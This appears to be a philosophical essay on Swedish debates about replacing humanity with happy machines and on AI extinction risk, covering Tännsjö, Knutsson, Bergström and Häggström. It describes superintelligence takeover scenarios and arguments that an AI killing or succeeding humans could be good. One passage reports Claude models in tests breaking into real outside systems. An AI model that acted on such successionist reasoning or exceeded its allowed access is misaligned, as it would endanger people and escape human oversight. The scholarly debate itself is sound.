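Samuelsson thought that creating artificial minds able to suffer was a greater moral risk than AI exterminating humanity. Biological creatures are limited in number and go numb or die under torture, but artificial minds could be copied without limit and programmed not to go numb. He imagined a digital concentration camp running in an endless loop, a million times a second. With little effort, one sadistic or merely bored person could multiply all the suffering in history in an afternoon, and people might not feel empathy for what happens inside a computer program.

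But he guessed that the most likely cause would be an attempt at technological progress that we regard as morally good, rather than sadism or curiosity. Creating a sky of blissful robots fits that description well. He wanted a ban on all AI development because he thought even limited versions would be very hard to control.

Samuelsson anticipated an answer much like Tännsjö's. He wrote that a classical utilitarian might expect most people to prefer creating happiness to creating pain, and would rename the essay "Artificial consciousnesses are our greatest ethical hope". He rejected this because he did not think happiness and suffering are symmetrical, since someone in pain wants the pain to stop far more strongly than a happy person wants to be happier. He also asked whether we would gamble, even at good odds, on a world where we might be tortured for ever.

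He conceded that one familiar argument for giving priority to suffering does not apply to digital minds. We seem able to suffer much more than we can enjoy, but a programmer might be able to remove the limits on both. His remaining arguments are unlikely to persuade Tännsjö, who counts how experiences feel and not how strongly people want them to change. Samuelsson's example of a despot who takes everyone's well-being for himself, leaving the total unchanged, shows at most that distribution matters, not that suffering weighs more than happiness.

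Even if Tännsjö rejects the asymmetry, he still has to worry about the risk, because he subtracts suffering from happiness. Suppose the machines have a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and, if sentient, would have either 5,000 billion units of happiness or 5,000 billion units of suffering. The table gives the expected values in billions of units. "Wait" means that humans carry on until they know how the machines would feel, and then replace themselves only if the machines would be happy.

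| Chance that sentient machines suffer | Replace now | Humans continue | Wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 500 | 100 | 590 |
| 30% | 200 | 100 | 443 |
| 45% | 50 | 100 | about 370 |

Immediate replacement is worse than continuing once the chance of suffering rises above 40 per cent. If the bad outcome were four times as large as the good one, which is conceivable given Samuelsson's remarks about limitless pain, this threshold would fall to 16 per cent. The same method can account for any suffering during the transition by subtracting it from the value of replacement.

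Waiting does best in every row because it avoids exchanging a happy humanity for machines that suffer or feel nothing. But the figures hold only if waiting loses nothing and reveals whether the machines would be sentient and happy. If the machines would certainly be happy once sentient, and the chance of sentience is 10 per cent, waiting remains better as long as the delay reduces the value of the machine future by less than 18 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance of sentience, that limit falls to 2 per cent. Someone already fairly confident that the machines would be happy therefore has less reason to wait.

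Samuelsson's own view of consciousness makes the other assumption doubtful. He thought it probably impossible to prove that a computer is conscious, for the same reason that nobody can prove that other people are. But waiting can be useful without proof, because evidence that lowered the probability of sentience from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would be enough to reverse the decision in the simplest example. Slower development would give people more time to find such evidence, although the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues for slowing down mainly because of the danger to humans.

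### Killing everyone and replacing them

In the examples so far, it has made no difference how humans disappear. Knutsson uses this point against traditional utilitarianism, the view that happiness and suffering have equal weight. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans, or even all sentient life on the planet, and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this is right if the future sum of well-being would be even slightly greater. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims already live in a world without suffering, but the theory still implies that it would be better to kill them if their replacements would have more well-being in total.

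The American philosopher Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument in 1984, but Knutsson found that philosophers had barely mentioned it since, though they continued to use a similar argument against negative utilitarianism, which seems to imply that we should destroy the world to end suffering. Hedenius had raised that difficulty for his own view in 1955. Knutsson counts Tännsjö among the recent supporters of the argument against negative utilitarianism, because in 2015 Tännsjö mentioned it shortly before concluding that suffering should not have absolute priority over happiness. Knutsson's main conclusion is that if a readiness to kill everyone is a reason to reject negative utilitarianism, traditional utilitarians have the same problem.

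Knutsson, who thanks Tännsjö for comments on an earlier version of the paper, says that Tännsjö has written favourably about replacing all humans but not, as far as he knows, about killing and replacing them. He adds that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind. The comparison with generations supports this reading, since new generations normally take over without killing their parents. But under the theory behind the passage, a peaceful transition is better than a violent one only if it leads to a larger sum of happiness.

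One of three replies utilitarians can give to such examples is to accept the implication and argue that killing would be less objectionable than it seems, because failing to create the greater happiness would be worse. Knutsson answers that the killings we find easiest to defend prevent something bad, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Killing people to make room for additional happiness, he argues, can't be defended in this way. He adds a case in which our successors have more happiness and more suffering than we do, but a larger net total. Traditional utilitarianism, unlike negative utilitarianism, favours killing us in this case.

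Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best option in real life. Utilitarians have strong practical reasons to cooperate with people who hold other views, and an attempt at replacement might fail and destroy an enormous amount of future happiness. The reply is stronger if machines can have their 5,000 billion units elsewhere in the universe while humans keep the Earth, because the total is then 5,100 billion and killing us would reduce it. This holds only if machines could not get more than 100 billion units from the resources we use.

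Knutsson grants that a careful and peaceful approach to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across a wide range of fields, is plausibly best for a traditional utilitarian. He also describes how such a system could have something like utilitarian values and still kill us. It might use up the resources we need to live, turn us into raw material for happier beings, or remove us because we threatened its plans. Someone might one day be confident enough of the system's values that utilitarianism would favour letting it kill us.

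Finally, utilitarians can distinguish between what makes an act right and how people should make decisions. They can argue that people who calculate before every act may do more harm than people firmly disposed not to kill, so we should cultivate that disposition. Knutsson replies that the killing would still be right by the theory's own standard. He also thinks it might be best for a few people, such as a president or a dictator, to be prepared to kill when the stakes are large enough. This distinction gives utilitarians a good reason to raise their children not to kill, but it doesn't remove the implication Knutsson objects to.

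Knutsson and Tännsjö disagree about more than killing. Knutsson believes there is no positive well-being, only suffering and its absence. On this view, the robots' bliss would have no value, and no successor would be better than machines that felt nothing. He changes Tännsjö's question to ask why we should not step down to spare future victims of extreme suffering.

Humans could be replaced without any killing if everyone freely decided to have no more children and left the world to machines. Some philosophers think that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes, so they would find nothing bad in this. Others think that even a voluntary end would be a tragedy, because humanity would lose everything it might still have experienced or achieved. A third group, to which Dietrich seems to belong, thinks that a world without humans would be better, though most of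 its members reject killing as a way to get there.

Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children the greatest of conceivable crimes, because it would end human happiness. Tännsjö's theory leads to the same verdict if the machines feel nothing and human lives are good on the whole, but if the machines are happier than we would have been, it implies that nothing of value has been lost and that the last generation has done what it ought to do. Some writers would not call this human extinction, since they count intelligent machines descended from our civilisation as part of humanity, but for Tännsjö the label doesn't matter because it doesn't change the total happiness.

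## The Swedish debate on AI risk, 2014 to 2026

When Tännsjö wrote in 2016 that he hoped happier beings would take our place, other Swedish writers were already discussing whether machines might eliminate humanity without anyone wanting it. Much of that discussion goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom argued that a machine about as intelligent as a human might improve itself and quickly become a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. It might then remove us for standing in the way of its goal, or use us as raw material. Bostrom called the task of preventing this the control problem.

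### Husfeldt's library and Bergström's programmer

In *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The monster in Turing's library"), the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015) explained the control problem through Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who orders an enchanted broom to fill a bathtub and cannot make it stop. The broom has no ill will and is only following its order. Husfeldt adds that a superintelligent broom would probably have killed the apprentice and thrown his body into the tub, since a human body is 70 per cent water.

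He took the danger seriously as a thought experiment but doubted that anyone would ever build such a machine. He imagined a library that contains every possible computer program. If a mind is a kind of computation, some volume in it describes Einstein's brain. Another must describe something far more intelligent, because evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible problem solver. That volume would be hard to find. Even a one-line Lisp program that prints "Hello, world!" is 23 characters long. With 128 possible characters in each position, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ strings of only 13 characters, and a computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a fifth.

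This rules out blind search, which was not among the routes Bostrom described. Husfeldt knew that other methods exist, since evolution produced the human brain through many small improvements. He thought that we did not know how to follow such a series of steps, and he considered machine learning an unlikely way to succeed. Developers have since made a lot of progress with machine learning. In *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (2023), the afterword to a new edition of his book *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking machines"), Olle Häggström described how the American company OpenAI had enlarged its language models from 1.5 billion to 175 billion adjustable parameters and seen their abilities grow with their size. He had become considerably more confident that this method could lead to AI that develops technology without human help.

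Husfeldt admitted that he was betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he could not define. He thought it might be wise to take Bostrom's worry seriously anyway, as with Pascal's wager.

Lars Bergström, the Stockholm philosopher who had argued with Hedenius about pessimism, took the danger less seriously. In his review of the Swedish translation, *Superintelligens* (2019), he wrote that a superintelligence does only what its programmer has directly or indirectly ordered it to do. He therefore blamed the programmer for anything stupid it does, and concluded that AI researchers are the ones who need to be controlled, which he thought was probably impossible. He also doubted that a machine would want anything. A pocket calculator solves the problems we give it but is not curious about arithmetic, and he saw no reason to expect a more general machine to be different.

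Husfeldt's broom also does only what its master ordered. The word "indirectly" covers all the results of an instruction, including the unforeseen ones that worried Bostrom. A machine can cause those without curiosity or a will of its own. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its Claude models, told during tests that they were in a simulation, had broken into real outside systems and discounted the evidence that the systems were real.

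### Why should humanity survive?

Bergström's question about values holds up better today than his view of machines. Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, surveys existential risks in *Here Be Dragons* (2016) and calls for more research on how to reduce them. In a review of the book, Bergström (2016) asked how Häggström knows that humanity's survival is desirable. Häggström does not believe in objective moral truths, and Bergström found no other argument for survival in the book. If Häggström's point was that most people value survival, Bergström wondered whether we ought to vote on the matter.

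Tännsjö thought the answer must depend on how future generations would live. If conscious robots replaced us, we would have to ask whether they would be better or worse off than humans would have been. They might avoid war and terrorism, and improve their own capacity for happiness until it far exceeded ours. Our disappearance might then be no more of a catastrophe than that of the Neanderthals. He wrote that from a hedonistic point of view it would rather be "bingo!"

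The critic reached the same conclusion about replacement as Tännsjö, though he did not share Tännsjö's theory. Either man could have reached it first. The critic's review appeared in the last issue of Filosofisk tidskrift for 2016, months after Tännsjö's article of 8 May, but Häggström had already answered a version of the review on his blog on 13 April.

Bergström also doubted that the robots would feel anything. Häggström leaned towards the computational theory of mind, which holds that consciousness consists of processing information in the right way. He argued that he would probably still believe a good friend had experiences if the friend turned out to have a computer behind his forehead. Bergström suspected that he would instead conclude the friend had been an artificial zombie all along, and added that neither reaction proves much. They also disagreed about Searle's Chinese room. Häggström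 held that the man with the rule book has a kind of split personality, one half of which knows Chinese. Bergström replied that he could play chess at grandmaster level if a grandmaster stood beside him and dictated the moves, but nobody would say that one of his selves was good at chess.

Bergström kept returning to the question of survival. In a review of a book by the physicist Ulf Danielsson, he wrote that our survival might feel urgent if we were the only civilisation in the multiverse, but that modern physics gives no support for thinking we are (Bergström, 2017). In 2019 he suggested that a superintelligence might find life meaningless and decide to end itself and us. He wrote that perhaps only our inferior intelligence makes so many of us find life bearable and believe that humanity ought to survive, in which case we can forget about the control problem.

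### From killer robots to the emergency brake

Häggström became the best-known Swedish advocate of the opposite attitude. His *Tänkande maskiner* (2021) covers both present and more distant dangers. In the chapter *Framtida AI utan AGI* ("Future AI without AGI"), he discusses weapons that choose their own targets. An army needs 100,000 soldiers to use 100,000 Kalashnikovs, but it could deploy 100,000 killer robots without a similar increase in personnel. By 2023 he thought that AI could bring "practically unlimited" good or lead to the extermination of humanity, perhaps within a decade or two.

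In a lecture in Lund in May 2025, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of fate"), Häggström (2025) ranked AI above climate change, the threat Tännsjö has written most about. One danger he described involves no violence. If people no longer improve on what AI does alone, competition will push them out of one decision after another until they can no longer influence the future. After the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, players took up a form of chess in which humans could consult a program. Interest collapsed in the late 2010s, when a human with a program could no longer beat a program alone. Häggström also cited a study in which doctors who used an AI system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did by itself.

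The other danger is a sudden takeover by a superintelligence. Häggström described it as a new species that would push us down to second place, and said we should not assume this ends well for the species left behind. A machine could take control without surpassing us at everything. It would need to be good enough at skills such as persuasion and programming, but he did not think it would have to know how to tie a shoelace.

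He also answered people who say that language models cannot be intelligent because they only predict the next word or multiply matrices. By the same reasoning, he replied, Einstein could not have been intelligent, since his brain consisted of atoms, none of which was intelligent. This shows that simple parts can make up an intelligent whole, but not that any particular machine is intelligent. Häggström wanted to halt development of the most powerful systems so that research on alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that put enough weight on human welfare, could catch up.

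### Who may risk everyone's life?

Häggström's fullest moral argument is in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). In his example, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge begins to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. You decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. A new model may do far more good than saving five minutes, he argues, but eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and nobody knows the probability of disaster. Unlike the driver, Altman has also not asked the people he puts at risk.

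No activity is free of risk, so there must be some probability of extinction that we can accept. The American computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest acceptable figure a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 per cent, because other things threaten humanity too and AI might save us from them. Häggström gives no figure for himself but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent.

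An expected-value calculation gives a much stricter limit. A one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. If we also count the future people who would never live, using Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶, the figure rises to ten billion. Häggström takes the first result very seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd advice. He now regards the second calculation as "an impractical detour", because he thinks there is no need to argue about people a million years from now if an AI may kill us and everyone we love by 2030.

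Doctors need each patient's informed consent, but Häggström concedes that this rule does not transfer well to large technical projects. If all eight billion people had a veto, hardly any such project could go ahead. Without a veto, individuals cannot opt out, so according to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson we should not call it informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from the population as a whole, which would require elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters know the subject well. He thinks the companies would need this consent even if nobody died, since their plans would transform the labour market and the rest of society.

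Nine years after Bergström wondered whether we should vote on humanity's survival, Häggström asked for something close to that vote. The leading companies are American, and an American majority cannot consent on behalf of Swedes or Indians any more than the taxi driver can consent on behalf of his passengers. Häggström wants American regulation followed by binding international agreements, but he does not explain how eight billion people could give a collective answer. This omission weakens his case against the companies less than it would weaken any future case for letting them proceed, because at present no electorate has given them a mandate.

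The Swedish election of 2026 did not come near to what he had asked for either. Two days before it, in Chalmers' *Politiken möter vetenskapen* (2026), Häggström and Anders Ådahl, a Centre Party member of parliament, discussed why the campaign had contained so little about AI. In December, Göran Hådén of the campaign group Pause AI Sverige called for cooperation between the political blocs and announced demonstrations, in *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* (2026) ("A broad unity government against the AI threats").

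Häggström's own essays had become blunter by then. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), written for the Swedish magazine Opulens, he called it unacceptable that eight billion people risk annihilation because a few thousand developers in northern California will not restrain themselves. In May, *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (2026) set out three ways we might survive: technical progress might stall, alignment might prove much easier than expected, or we might stop the race. Anyone who opposes stopping it because they think we will be fine is relying on one of the first two. Häggström finds both possible but is not willing to bet humanity's future on them.

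### About fifty answers

On 11 November 2026 Svenska Dagbladet, a major Swedish daily, published estimates of "P(doom)" from about 50 researchers. The reporter, Henning Eklund, defined this as the probability that advanced AI, before 2050, causes human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Häggström (2026) writes in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra* that the answers varied widely. Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University put the risk at zero because nobody had clearly shown that AI systems can deliberately get round safety measures or hide their intentions. The three highest figures came from mathematicians at Chalmers: Torbjörn Lundh, Johan Wästlund and Häggström himself.

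Häggström objected that Papapetrou was wrong about the evidence and that his conclusion would not follow even if he were right. A football team that has not clearly shown it can beat its next opponent still has some chance of winning. Two months earlier, *Svensk professor om AI-risken* (Söderlund, 2026) had reported in the business press the view of a more moderate sceptic, a Swedish professor who considered the risk low but impossible to rule out.

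Eklund asked the three mathematicians why their estimates were the highest. Häggström thinks computer scientists have a taboo against discussing anything more advanced than existing technology. He attributed it to the two "AI winters", in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, when funding dried up after researchers had promised too much, but he called his evidence anecdotal. Wästlund recalled a five-in-a-row program he had written at school in the 1980s. It only gave each empty square a score and played the highest, yet his classmates thought it seemed to plan and to want to win. He concluded that people underestimate what simple computations can do until they have seen it, but he also admitted that the three colleagues may have influenced one another. Their estimates are therefore hardly independent, and the survey is better evidence of how much Swedish researchers disagree than of how large the risk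 is.

Eklund's definition also involves a value judgment, because a permanent loss of human control counts as doom whatever happens afterwards. The definition would probably include even a peaceful transition to Tännsjö's blissful robots.

### Häggström and Tännsjö

There is no known published exchange between Häggström and Tännsjö about AI, and it is unclear whether Tännsjö was among the researchers Svenska Dagbladet asked. But both have written enough that their views can be compared.

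Häggström and Tännsjö would both call it terrible if a machine that felt nothing killed everyone tomorrow. For Häggström, the deaths of the people now alive are reason enough. This also gives him an answer to Bergström, because we can object to eight billion killings without first settling whether humanity's survival is valuable in itself. On Tännsjö's theory, those deaths also matter, but mainly as a small part of a larger loss. If 10¹⁶ future people would have lived equally good lives, those alive today make up fewer than one in a million of the lives at stake. The appeal to future people, which Häggström calls a detour, is therefore nearly the whole argument on the total view.

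They disagree openly about whether happier beings should succeed us. Häggström describes "AI successionism", the view that we should welcome a handover to AI, as a minority position. In the same essay he mentions a "hedonium apocalypse" (hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) while considering whether an objectively true morality might restrain a superintelligence. Such a morality could save us, he writes, only if it favours humans "rather than, say, sacrificing us". Tännsjö's theory might not meet this condition.

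But Häggström does not seem to insist on biology. According to Bergström, Häggström was inclined to think in 2016, with some hesitation, that a digital copy of a person's mind would still be that person, who would not have died as long as the copy existed. If so, a future without human bodies might still contain us. Tännsjö does not require any such continuity between us and his robots.

Häggström is closer to Tännsjö on machine sentience than Bergström is. He has long found it plausible that computers can feel joy and pain, and in May 2026 he published an essay on AI consciousness, which he lists in *Crunch Time for Humanity*, that partly defends the biologist Richard Dawkins's view of Claude. Unlike Tännsjö's case for replacement, his argument about risk does not depend on machine sentience. He defines intelligence as the ability to predict and plan to reach given goals, and a machine could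 have that ability without feeling anything.

The last disagreement is about permission. Häggström thinks that a company wrongs people when it risks their lives without a democratic mandate, even if the gamble succeeds. Under hedonistic utilitarianism, a lack of consent matters only through its effects, such as the fear and conflict that a reckless company may cause. Tännsjö hopes for a global despotism that can stop climate change, which shows that he would do without democratic consent if humanity's survival required it. He is not known to have said that an AI company may gamble with everyone's life, and his theory often counts against such a gamble. If a ten-year pause reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and 10¹⁶ future lives were at stake, it would save 10¹⁴ lives on average. That would justify a very large sacrifice by the eight billion people who had to wait for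 the benefits of AI.

Tännsjö could therefore support Häggström's emergency brake for reasons that Häggström prefers to leave out. They would disagree if a company could show convincingly that its machines would be far happier than we are and make better use of the Earth. Tännsjö's theory implies that the company should then go ahead, even without people's consent, unless a better option was available. Häggström has written that he would not simply let the companies proceed even if they solved alignment, because people have a right not to have their lives suddenly uprooted without their consent.
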